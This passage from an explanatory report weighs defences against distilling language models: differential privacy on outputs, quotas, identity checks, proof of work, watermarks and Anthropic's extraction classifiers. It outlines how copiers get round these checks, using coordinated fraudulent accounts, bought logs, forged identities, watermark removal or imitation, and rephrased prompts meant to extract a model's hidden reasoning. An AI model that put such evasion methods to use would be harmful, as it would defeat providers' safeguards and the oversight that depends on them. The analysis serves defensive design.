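and otherwise replaces it with one of the others, chosen at random.

Suppose a provider applies this to every token of a finished 500-token answer, using a vocabulary of 50,000. At ε = 10 the true token survives about 31% of the time, so the customer receives roughly 350 random tokens mixed with 150 real ones. To keep 95% of the tokens, the provider needs

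$$\varepsilon = \ln(19 \times 49{,}999) \approx 13.8$$

for each token, or about 6,900 for the whole answer. Even then, 25 of the 500 tokens are random. In the train example, a random token might replace the "35" in "2 hours 35 minutes", or put a fragment of another language in the middle of a sentence. In a computer program, one such token is often enough to stop it from running.

The last column of this table uses the formula from Kairouz and colleagues for the extra samples needed to estimate how often each token occurs.

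| Possible tokens | ε per token | True tokens kept | Random tokens in 500 | ε for the answer | Samples a copier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10 | 31% | 347 | 5,000 | 10.7 times as many |
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 50% | 250 | 5,400 | 4 times |
| 50,000 | 13.8 | 95% | 25 | 6,900 | 1.1 times |
| 50,000 | 17.7 | 99.9% | 0.5 | 8,900 | No noticeable increase |
| 50 | 6.8 | 95% | 25 | 3,400 | 1.1 times |

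If half of the tokens are random, the text is unreadable, but by this estimate a copier needs only four times as many samples. If 5% are random, the text is still full of errors, and the copier needs about 11% more samples. Training a student is more complicated than estimating frequencies, so these figures are only a guide. A copier can also run an ordinary language model over the answers to find the tokens that don't fit and repair or remove them.

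In the last row, the provider draws replacements from only 50 candidates, and the budget for the answer falls to about 3,400. The candidates might be the model's 50 most likely tokens at each step, which would make the errors less jarring. But the guarantee now covers only which of the 50 candidates was the true one. The mechanism doesn't hide the choice of candidates, which depends on the prompt and the model.

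A budget of 6,900 guarantees nothing useful. The factor $e^{6900}$ has about 3,000 digits, while the number of possible 500-token answers has about 2,350, so an observer who starts with no idea of the answer could become practically certain of it. Even for a single token at ε = 13.8, an observer who starts by giving every token a chance of 1 in 50,000 would be 95% sure that the released token is the true one.

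A tighter budget would make the text useless. If the provider limited the whole answer to ε = 1, each token would get 0.002, and the true token would be about as likely to appear as any other token.

Better mechanisms can't solve this. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) proves that, when ε is large enough, randomised response preserves more information about the true value than any other mechanism at the same ε. The definition of local differential privacy also limits how often any mechanism can return the right token. A mechanism that returns token $y$ with probability $q$ when $y$ is true must return $y$ with probability at least $q e^{-\varepsilon}$ when any of the other 49,999 tokens is true. Adding these bounds up over all tokens shows that the average chance of returning the right one can't exceed that of randomised response.

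A provider can get a much smaller privacy budget by treating the whole answer as one value. The model could write 50 complete answers, and the provider could return the best one 95% of the time and a random one of the other 49 the rest of the time. This reduces the budget from 3,400 to 6.8. However, the mechanism hides only which answer the provider preferred. The teacher wrote all 50, so a student can learn from whichever one it receives.

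### Hiding the whole behaviour

In principle, a provider could apply the definition of local differential privacy to the model itself. Any output would then have to be almost equally likely under the provider's strong model and a weak one. A copier could learn little from the outputs about what makes the strong model better, however it used them.

Customers would lose the same advantage. Suppose the weak model solves a certain problem 10% of the time. If the total budget is ε = 1, the defended strong model can solve it at most 27% of the time, because

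$$0.10 \times e^{1} \approx 0.27$$

To keep a 90% success rate on that one problem, the provider needs a privacy budget of at least $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If both models attempt 100 such problems independently, the budget must be at least $100 \ln 9$, or about 220. The customer pays for the difference between the two models, and any budget small enough to hide that difference from a copier also removes it from the service.

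This argument doesn't rule out every defence that changes answers. A defence can harm a student without hiding the model's ability, as the methods based on proxy students try to do. But those methods rely on assumptions about how students train, which differential privacy doesn't need.

### Methods that protect people instead

Differential privacy has well-established uses in language models, mostly to protect the people whose data pass through them. Providers may see these methods advertised alongside defences against copying, so it helps to distinguish what each one limits.

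| Method | Where the noise goes | What it limits | What a copier can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | The updates to the model's weights | What the model reveals about any one training record | Everything the finished model can do |
| Private prediction | Each output of an ordinarily trained model | What the outputs reveal about any one training record | The model's general behaviour |
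| Noise in prompts | The user's text, before it leaves the user | What the provider learns about that text | The answers the model returns |
| Noise in answers | The answer | What one release reveals about one true answer | Patterns over many answers |

**Private training** usually means DP-SGD, a form of the standard training procedure that caps each example's influence on the weights and adds noise to every update. If a company trains a model on customers' emails, the finished model should behave almost the same whether or not a particular email was among them. This limits training-data extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reproduce its training text, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a certain record was in the training data. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces both leaks to memorisation.

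Findings differ on how much differential privacy reduces a model's performance. The same paper cites work in which careful tuning kept privately trained models competitive, while *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) cites studies that found severe losses. A selective version protects only the sensitive parts of each record, but the developer has to know which parts those are.

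A capability survives private training because it doesn't depend on any single record. A model that learned arithmetic from a million problems would know it just as well without one of them, and could still teach it to a student. In *DP-OPD*, Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) show that privacy and distillation are compatible. They trained a student with DP-SGD at ε = 2 while a fixed teacher graded each token the student wrote. On Yelp reviews, the student's perplexity was 41.7, compared with 44.2 for an earlier private distillation method that relies on synthetic text. On patents, it was 30.6 compared with 32.4. The privacy guarantee protected the training records while the student learned from the teacher.

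A differential privacy guarantee carries over to a copy, because no computation on a differentially private output can weaken the protection without access to the original records. If someone distils a privately trained model, the people in that model's training data stay protected, but the copy can still compete with the provider's model.

**Private prediction** leaves training unchanged and adds noise to each output. *PerProb* (2025) tested a close relative of it against membership inference, with noise on a model's output probabilities during training and budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2. The noise came from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose width is

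$$\frac{\Delta f}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta f$ is the most that the protected thing can change the output. This formula explains why the same technique can be cheap for one purpose and ruinous for another. If a single training record can move a probability by at most 0.001, then at ε = 1 the noise has a width of 0.001, and customers will hardly notice it. If the provider wants to hide whether the output came from its own model or an entirely different one, the probability could move from 0 to 1. The noise would then need a width of 1, which would swamp every probability. The budget is also per output, so the protection of a training record weakens as customers ask more questions.

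**Noise in prompts** protects customers from the provider. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies local differential privacy to the characters a user types. The provider sees a noisy version of the prompt, which could hide a name or an account number, but the model answers as usual. A copier can still collect those answers, and has no reason to add noise to prompts that contain no secrets.

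### Proposals to use it against distillation

Research on copying mostly reflects this division. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* describes defence against model extraction as a use that differential privacy was not originally intended for. Zhao and colleagues classify differential privacy as a method for protecting training data in their survey of extraction attacks. Jiang left it out of the experiment on paraphrased and corrupted answers, classing it as a defence of the model rather than of its output. The method in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* alters the output but does not use a privacy budget.

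No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied local differential privacy to a language model's answers and then trained a student on them. The closest is *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, NeurIPS workshop, 2025). Gaikwad criticises watermarking and monitoring for acting only after information has leaked, and proposes a privacy lock that would block knowledge transfer at the data interface and make models impossible to distil.

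The mechanism randomises fields in a language model's usage logs, which hold one record per user, not the text the model writes. It treats values rarer than 1% separately and hides them. For common values it uses RAPPOR, which writes a category as a row of bits with a single 1 and flips each bit at random. A central program then corrects for the flips, estimates how common each category is, and tracks the total privacy budget.

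The test used simulated records from 1,000 users, with 20 categories in each field and a 25% chance of flipping a bit, and involved no language model or student model. An attacker who sent repeated queries could soon recover the pattern of the common categories. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.85 after 10 queries and 0.99 after 50. Gaikwad presents the plateau near 0.99 as a fixed ceiling on extraction, but an attacker at that level has little left to learn about the ranking. The result is a good demonstration of RAPPOR's purpose, which is to recover totals without exposing individuals.

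The stated privacy budget, ε, is also too low. Gaikwad calculates it from a single flipped bit and gets 1.1, but two categories differ in two bits, so the formula that Kairouz and colleagues give for RAPPOR yields 2.2. The accompanying program instead uses the many-valued form of randomised response, where a 25% chance of changing one of 20 categories gives an ε of about 4.

Gaikwad claims protection equivalent to ε = 0 for rare values. The proof bounds the chance that a rare value will look common in a sample, but it doesn't show that an observer can't tell one rare value from another. The program hides rare categories by not releasing them individually. This is sensible for logs, but a model that withheld every unusual word would be of little use.

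Gaikwad acknowledges that the method treats tokens as independent, although the tokens in a sentence depend on one another, and that real vocabularies exceed 50,000 tokens. The claim that students would train poorly on the randomised data remains untested.

A provider that wants the differential privacy guarantee for its training records should use private training, and use a different defense against distillation. It could try to enforce a privacy budget for answers by refusing further requests once an account has used it up. With ε = 1 for each yes-or-no answer and a total of 100, a customer would receive 100 answers, about 27 of them wrong. Most of the protection against copying would come from refusing requests, which a provider can do without making any answer wrong.

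## Limiting how much one customer can collect

A quota limits how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given period. It does not reduce the accuracy of answers or affect customers who stay below the limit. Providers can also restrict who may open an account, and set the price of each request or the amount of computation a customer must do to make one. Quotas work best when each customer has only one account.

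### The campaigns of February 2026

The figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 offer a test. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them, which gives an average per account of

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 670$$

Honest customers can easily exceed 670 requests. A coding agent may send 50 while fixing one bug, so a developer would reach that number after about 13 bugs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one virology researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

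Individual campaigns differed widely from the average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges per account, and a quota might have slowed it down. Later campaigns varied just as much. The table combines figures from the September report with those for Alibaba's spring campaign, which *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) takes from Anthropic's letter to American lawmakers.

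| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

If a provider allows $q$ exchanges per account per day, a copier who wants $N$ exchanges in $T$ days needs

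$$A = \frac{N}{qT}$$

accounts. With a quota of 100 a day, Alibaba would have needed 6,400 accounts for its spring campaign, and it had about four times as many. To slow that campaign, Anthropic would have had to set the quota below 26 a day, which a coding agent could use up halfway through one bug. On Alibaba's busiest day, though, a quota of 100 would have required 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. A quota makes a copier buy more accounts, so its value depends on how hard accounts are to get.

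### Resellers and proxy networks

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and a large market has grown up to supply it. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the transfer stations at the centre of this market. These are servers outside China that forward customers' requests to Anthropic from their own pools of accounts and send back the answers. Customers set their software to use the station's address instead of Anthropic's and pay through WeChat or Alipay, usually 70 to 90% less than the official price.

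The stations can charge so little partly because they exploit Anthropic's offers. They register accounts in bulk to collect a $5 free credit, resell other people's unused quota, and abuse corporate and educational discounts. They also split $200 monthly subscriptions among several users, since a subscription buys far more tokens than $200 would at the pay-per-token price. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards. Separate businesses supply accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment cards, so a station can replace a banned account within hours.

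Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. A strict quota on such a network slows students and programmers as much as whoever is copying the model, and every account can look normal. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

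A copier who buys from a reseller can't be sure which model wrote the answers. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services in which answers sold as Gemini 2.5's scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through Google's own API. Student models trained on such answers would learn from a weaker model than the copier paid for.

### Identity checks and regional limits

Anthropic requires a phone number and a foreign credit card with a matching billing address. Since September 2025, it has also refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. In April 2026, it began asking selected users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can trigger this check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

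These checks make accounts more expensive, but people still get around them. According to Qian, sellers use forged documents and deepfakes, or pay people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. Her evidence for the paid recruits comes partly from informal conversations, but a similar trade has been documented. Traders sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each to pass the checks of Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their eyes. At $30 an identity, 24,000 accounts would cost $720,000, which a large company could afford but would be a serious expense for a small copier. Criminals may also reuse the recruits' faces to open bank accounts.

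Identity checks can make quotas more effective by letting a provider apply one limit to all of an organisation's accounts. This works for honest companies and careless copiers, but fails when each account is registered under a different real person's name.

### Price and proof of work

Raising the price of every token discourages copying only if copiers are more sensitive to price than other customers, and the companies that Anthropic accuses probably aren't. The 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for distilling DeepSeek-R1 would cost $40,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million, and $4,000 to $12,000 at a reseller's discount. If the price rose with volume, large honest customers would pay the most, while a copier with thousands of accounts would stay at the lowest rate. Capping the tokens included in flat-rate subscriptions is more useful because it removes some of the resellers'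 discount.

A daily cap on tokens distinguishes copying from ordinary use better than a cap on requests does. A company that uses the model to label messages makes many requests but receives only a word or two for each, whereas someone copying the model wants long answers. Limiting the length of each answer is less useful, since the customer can ask the model to continue.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes requiring computation from customers instead of money. Before releasing an answer, the provider sends the customer's computer a puzzle. The computer must find a suffix for a given text so that the hash of the combined text begins with $k$ zero bits. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. The provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

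The provider makes the puzzles harder for customers whose requests seem to reveal more than an ordinary user's. To estimate how much each request reveals, it trains up to 250 extra models on its own data and checks whether they agree on the answer. If they disagree, the provider takes that as a sign that the true answer is informative.

In a test on an image classifier, the puzzles increased the time for an honest user's 9,000 requests from 148 to 182 seconds. For a copier who sent unrelated pictures, the time rose from 148 seconds to over six and a half hours. But for a copier who sent 8,000 related pictures, the time rose only from 132 to 163 seconds, and the copy was much more accurate (91.7% compared with 64.0%).

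The puzzles therefore penalised unusual requests more than successful copying. Someone distilling a language model sends ordinary maths problems and programming tasks, so the method would probably treat that person like an honest user. Splitting the work among accounts would also keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each request separately to prevent this, but leave the idea for future work. Proof of work also wastes electricity and takes longer on slow computers, and a provider that already charges for tokens doesn't need it to impose a cost.

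### How much data a copier needs

A quota protects a model only if the copier needs more data than the quota allows. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a strong reasoning student on 1,000 examples. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in maths, and collected a reasoning trace and answer for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose the final 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces.

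The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, improved from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500. Its AIME score reached 56.7% when the researchers extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

The figure of 1,000 excludes the traces the team collected and discarded. Training on a random 1,000 raised the AIME score only to 36.7%, while training on the full 59,000 raised it to 53.3%. Those scores are 11 and 16 correct answers out of 30, so chance could explain part of the gap. A copier could send fewer requests by first using models on its own computers to remove the easy questions, then asking the teacher only about the remaining 24,500 or so. At 670 exchanges per account, that would take 37 accounts.

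Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples are enough because the student already learned to reason during its original training, and the traces only activate that ability. If they are right, a small dataset works only for a student that is already strong in the subject. More data still helps. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples from R1, scored 72.6% on AIME. Training on 1,000 examples gave about half of that student's advantage over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

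Later studies agree that selection saves data, but they don't find that 1,000 examples are enough in general. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained students on up to 500,000 traces in subjects from engineering to law. Scores in maths and science kept rising with the amount of data, even with randomly picked examples. They warn that small curated sets, which mostly cover maths and code, may not help much in other subjects. In *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026), a small student trained on 50,000 selected examples beat one trained on 600,000, but its score still rose from 28.1% to 35.1% as the selected set grew from 10,000 to 50,000. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) adds that the strongest model is not always the best teacher. It recommends collecting one answer per question from several candidate teachers and running a quick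 training test on each. A copier can therefore choose a target before using much of any quota.

The table shows how many accounts a copier would need to collect datasets of these sizes in 30 days, at one example per exchange.

| Dataset | Exchanges | Accounts at 100 a day | Accounts at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, final selection | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| s1, everything collected | 59,029 | 20 | 99 |
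| NaturalThoughts, largest set | 500,000 | 167 | 834 |
| DeepSeek's own students | 800,000 | 267 | 1,334 |
| MiniMax's campaign | 13 million | About 4,300 | About 21,700 |

Quotas therefore do little to stop someone who wants to copy one skill. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. At 100 prompts a day each, 34 accounts could send 100,000 in a month. The difficulty of the skill also matters. Allouah and colleagues raised a small Llama student above 50% on school arithmetic, but it reached only 12 to 16% on the harder MATH test, compared with 11% when trained on bare answers.

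Copying broad ability takes far more data than copying a narrow skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and Wallace (2023) trained students on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The students picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the data did not cover well. They concluded that closing the gap would take an "unwieldy amount" of data or a better starting model. Copiers now have better starting models and much more data. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, at least 1,000 times as much as the largest set in that experiment.

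Reasoning may also transfer more widely than facts. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation helped models gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, a quota only on sensitive subjects will leave much of the danger in place.

### Conversations bought from other people

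A copier can avoid quotas by buying conversations that other people have already had with the model. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that foreign developers were buying logs of conversations held through legitimate accounts. Each user had stayed within the limits and asked questions for their own purposes, so the provider had nothing to detect in their accounts.

Anthropic gives the example of SenseTime, a Chinese company whose training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that recorded their users. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations.

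In the spring, Qian could not verify how widely proxy operators sold their logs, though several Chinese developers told her that the profit came from the logs. She also found datasets of Claude's reasoning, with no clear source, on the public site Hugging Face. Anthropic's later findings support her suspicion about the companies it names, but not about the whole market.

Logs from coding agents are especially valuable because they contain real engineering problems, every step the model took, and often a person's confirmation that the result worked. But the buyer can't choose the questions, so bought logs suit a copier who wants general coding ability better than one who needs, say, 50,000 hard geometry problems. The sales also expose the people who wrote the prompts, who may have included company secrets and rarely know that anyone is selling their logs.

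### How much the accused companies gained

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copier learned. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February figures were too few to have made a noticeable difference to its next model. The s1 result weakens that argument because the s1 dataset had only 1,000 examples, but those were mainly maths, while DeepSeek spread its requests over grading, reasoning and politically sensitive questions. Anthropic has since counted over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July.

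Interconnects accepts that the data could have meaningfully improved Moonshot's and MiniMax's later training, but doubts that it was crucial. Answers from another model sometimes make a student model worse, and the companies still had to run their own reinforcement learning. Some exchanges also served other purposes. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, though they also collected such exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of the more than 3 million exchanges counted over ten days in June to clean up data it already had.

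Anthropic replies that its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This finding makes some benefit likely, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question and has not published the experiment. An independent estimate of the benefit would require training the same model with and without the collected data, which only the accused companies could do.

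### Who bears the cost

Strict limits hurt honest users who look like copiers. Academic researchers often need large amounts of model output, as the s1 team did when it collected 59,000 traces. Interconnects notes that the open model Olmo 3 used a 20-billion-token training set of a kind that developers can build through APIs. Interconnects estimates 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so building a set that size would take 0.8 to 2 million exchanges, as many as some of the campaigns above. Groups without their own large computers depend most on API access, because they pay only for what they use.

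In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers exploited those routes most often. The change is reasonable, but it adds checks for people with little money and time. A start-up can also hit a quota on the day its product becomes popular, when a pause in service does it the most harm.

People in excluded regions lose access altogether, although most of them have no part in copying. Customers of transfer stations include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, users in China often report that Anthropic suspended them without warning. Those who turn to resellers may receive a weaker model than they paid for and have their conversations sold. Regional limits can therefore push honest users into the market that supplies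 copiers with logs.

A provider can make limits less disruptive for legitimate customers by starting new accounts on a low token limit and raising it automatically as they build a record of payment and use. It can also count usage across an organisation, warn customers before they reach a limit, and offer researchers a larger allowance for a named project. The American agencies' advice to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage fits this approach. A copier can still wait for its accounts to age, but it must then pay for and maintain thousands of them before it can collect much.

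## Choosing between prevention, watermarking and monitoring

Quotas and the other preventive measures make copying slower or less rewarding, but they don't reveal who is copying a provider's model or whether a rival has succeeded. Monitoring can help identify the accounts involved, and a watermark can help show that a rival's model learned from the provider's outputs.

| | Prevention | Watermarking | Monitoring |
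|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before or while outputs leave the provider | After someone has trained a student | While a copier is collecting outputs |
| What it proves | Nothing about who is copying | That a model probably learned from marked outputs, directly or through someone else | That accounts behaved like a copier's, not that anyone trained a model |
| Cost to honest users | Everyone loses some function, quality or volume | Little measured loss of quality | Nothing for most; blocks, bans or charges for those flagged by mistake |
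| What defeats it | Training on whatever remains visible | Rewriting the text, removing the mark or imitating it | Spreading requests over unconnected accounts, or buying other people's conversations |
| What the owner can do with the result | Nothing more | Support an accusation or a lawsuit | Block, cap, charge or ban at once |

### How a student inherits a watermark

A text watermark uses the random choice between tokens. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' 2023 design, the provider uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. The division keeps changing, so readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

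A student trained on this text learns the teacher's usual token choices in each context, including the slight preference for green tokens. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models pick up such a bias, and they called a watermark that transfers this way radioactive.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked model should then choose green tokens about 50% of the time. If a suspect writes $n$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the owner can calculate how far that is from chance:

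$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, $z$ is 4, and an unmarked model would score that high in about one test in 30,000. The same 52% in a 500-token answer gives a $z$ of only 0.9, which an unmarked model would reach in about one test in five. An owner therefore needs a lot of text from the suspect model, and has to leave out repeated phrases to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

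Watermarking does not make copying less useful. In *TextSeal* (2026), a teacher model generated reasoning traces with each of three watermarks and without a watermark. The researchers removed problems that the student model could already solve, so that it could learn from every trace. All the students trained on these traces improved by 10 to 15% on GSM8K, and the watermarks made no significant difference.

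The researchers tested for the inherited bias by feeding each training trace back into the student and recording the token it predicted as most likely at every position. This requires access to the student's predictions and the text it trained on. If the rival publishes its weights, the owner can get the predictions, and might find the text in its own records of suspicious accounts. *Watermark Basins* (2026) calls this kind of test idealised and develops one that needs only ordinary queries to the suspect model, so an owner can use it when the rival keeps its weights private.

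A student can inherit a mark without seeing any of the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the students' own answers, favouring certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The students adopted those preferences, and the owner could still detect them after further training, though targeted removal weakened them more. This matters because copiers also use strong models as graders. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

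Trace rewriting can make reasoning harder to learn from, and it can also plant a watermark. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* sets four goals for the watermark. The owner should detect it in nearly every student model trained on rewritten traces and in almost none trained on clean ones. The rewriting should also leave the accuracy of both the teacher and the student unchanged.

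The last of these goals conflicts with rewriting for prevention, which aims to make the student worse. A provider that rewrites traces therefore has to choose between weakening the copy and being able to recognise it. It also has to set a strict limit on false alarms, because at a rate of 1%, a provider that tests 100 innocent models should expect to accuse one of them.

### What a watermark can prove

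Some providers will have a watermark whether or not they want it as a defense against copying. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic’s new AI text watermarking method make Claude’s responses worse?* explains that Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2, 2026, requires AI providers to mark generated text. Anthropic's method builds on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and covers texts of more than 200 tokens from new Claude models. Anthropic is also working on an API for detecting the mark.

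Such a mark is weak evidence about an individual text. A person might have written a marked essay and asked Claude only to proofread it, as Business Standard's *Claude AI Watermark* points out. Paraphrasing, translation or heavy editing can make the mark undetectable, so its absence doesn't prove much. Claude's mark also doesn't identify a customer, so it can't show which account supplied a rival's training data.

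Detecting a watermark in a suspect model also does not prove that its developer queried the teacher. According to *DITTO* (2025), a student can inherit a detectable trace even when only a small fraction of its training data carries the watermark. As people publish more marked text, a developer who trained on ordinary web pages might therefore test positive. *DITTO* also shows that an attacker can imitate another model's watermark, so a mark alone does not prove its source. *δ-Steal* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a copier can use local differential privacy to evade watermark detection.

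To show that a rival broke the terms of service, an owner has to connect the rival with an account that accepted them. That evidence comes from monitoring, not from the watermark. A company that bought conversations from a data vendor may never have accepted the terms.

When someone resells a model's output, a watermark has an advantage over monitoring because it stays in the text, so a model the buyer trains on that text may still show a trace of it.

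### From unusual requests to linked accounts

PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) is an early example of monitoring. It compares the distribution of a customer's successive requests with that of ordinary use and raises an alarm when they differ. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) groups PRADA with watermarking among defences that act only after extraction has succeeded. That grouping is too pessimistic about monitoring in general, because a provider that notices copying early can stop it before the copier has enough data.

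A single customer's requests to a language model may look normal. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. Any company might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

In October 2026, Anthropic described several measures that work together. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that two classifiers look for requests that try, directly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. They have blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to reproduce it between tags. Anthropic had people inside and outside the company attack the classifiers, and fixed the weaknesses they found. It puts the false positive rate (honest requests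 blocked by mistake) below 0.1%. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic considers the system "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against bioweapons.

Anthropic also combines signals from different accounts. Similar wording, shared payment methods and the timing of requests can reveal a campaign that could not be detected from any single account. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts this way, in some cases within two hours of a campaign's start. It lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

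Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. The charge applies only in categories where Anthropic measures fewer than 0.1% false positives, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). In those categories, a copier who tries many phrasings until one works now also pays for the blocked attempts.

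The measures cost Anthropic money as well. The Tribune reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the possible loss at about 5 to 7% of revenue. A smaller provider with few other customers might find such a loss harder to accept.

### What the fall of 90 to 99% counts

Anthropic reports a 90 to 99% fall in reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform. This figure excludes final answers, code and tool calls, and does not measure how good the resulting student models are.

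Anthropic made the estimate itself, and no outside body has audited it. The company can only count extraction that it recognises. If a copier switches to a new method that nobody notices, the measured total falls even if the real total does not.

The whole reduction also can't be attributed to monitoring, because Anthropic changed its interface over the same period. It introduced preserved thinking for new API accounts and a rule that stops older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Two measures that each independently removed 70% of the harvest would together remove 91%, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. The total could therefore reach 90% even if monitoring and the interface changes would each have removed much less alone.

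Even a large percentage reduction in harvested data can leave a copier with a useful amount. If a copier was harvesting the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for distilling DeepSeek-R1, a fall of 90 to 99% leaves 40 to 400 million. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model that was strong at maths on 1,000 traces, which is about 5 million tokens if each trace is 5,000 tokens long. The reduction Anthropic reported should therefore hinder copying broad ability much more than copying one skill.

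Anthropic's figure has some outside support. According to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), a researcher at a large Chinese technology company told 36Kr that useful data which once took one attempt may now take ten. The team then has to filter and clean the results. This is one anonymous person's impression of American providers in general, but a tenfold rise in attempts is consistent with a fall of about 90%.

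The largest uncertainty is how copiers will respond. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attack on the full set of protections and doesn't know how long the gains will last. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they raise its cost considerably. A provider should therefore keep measuring and attacking its own system after an initial success.

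### False alarms

Even a false-positive rate below 0.1% can block many honest requests when a provider handles a very large number of them. At a rate of 0.1%, a provider that receives 10 million honest requests wrongly blocks 10,000. Whether most blocked requests come from copiers depends on how many copiers there are. The figures in the table are for classifiers assumed to catch 90% of extraction attempts.

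| Extraction attempts among 10 million honest requests | Attempts blocked | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

During a large copying campaign, nearly every block is correct. If the defence then deters most copiers and attempts fall from 100,000 to 10,000, more than half of the remaining blocks affect honest customers, even though the classifiers are as accurate as before. A provider that sets its penalties during a campaign should review them when it ends.

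A single block is too little evidence for a ban. If errors were independent, a developer who sends 1,000 requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block and a 0.4% chance of five or more. In practice they aren't independent, because someone whose work resembles extraction will trigger the same classifier repeatedly. A teacher building a tutoring program, for instance, may constantly ask the model to set out every step. The provider should therefore look for other signs of coordination and have a person review the case before it bans an account.

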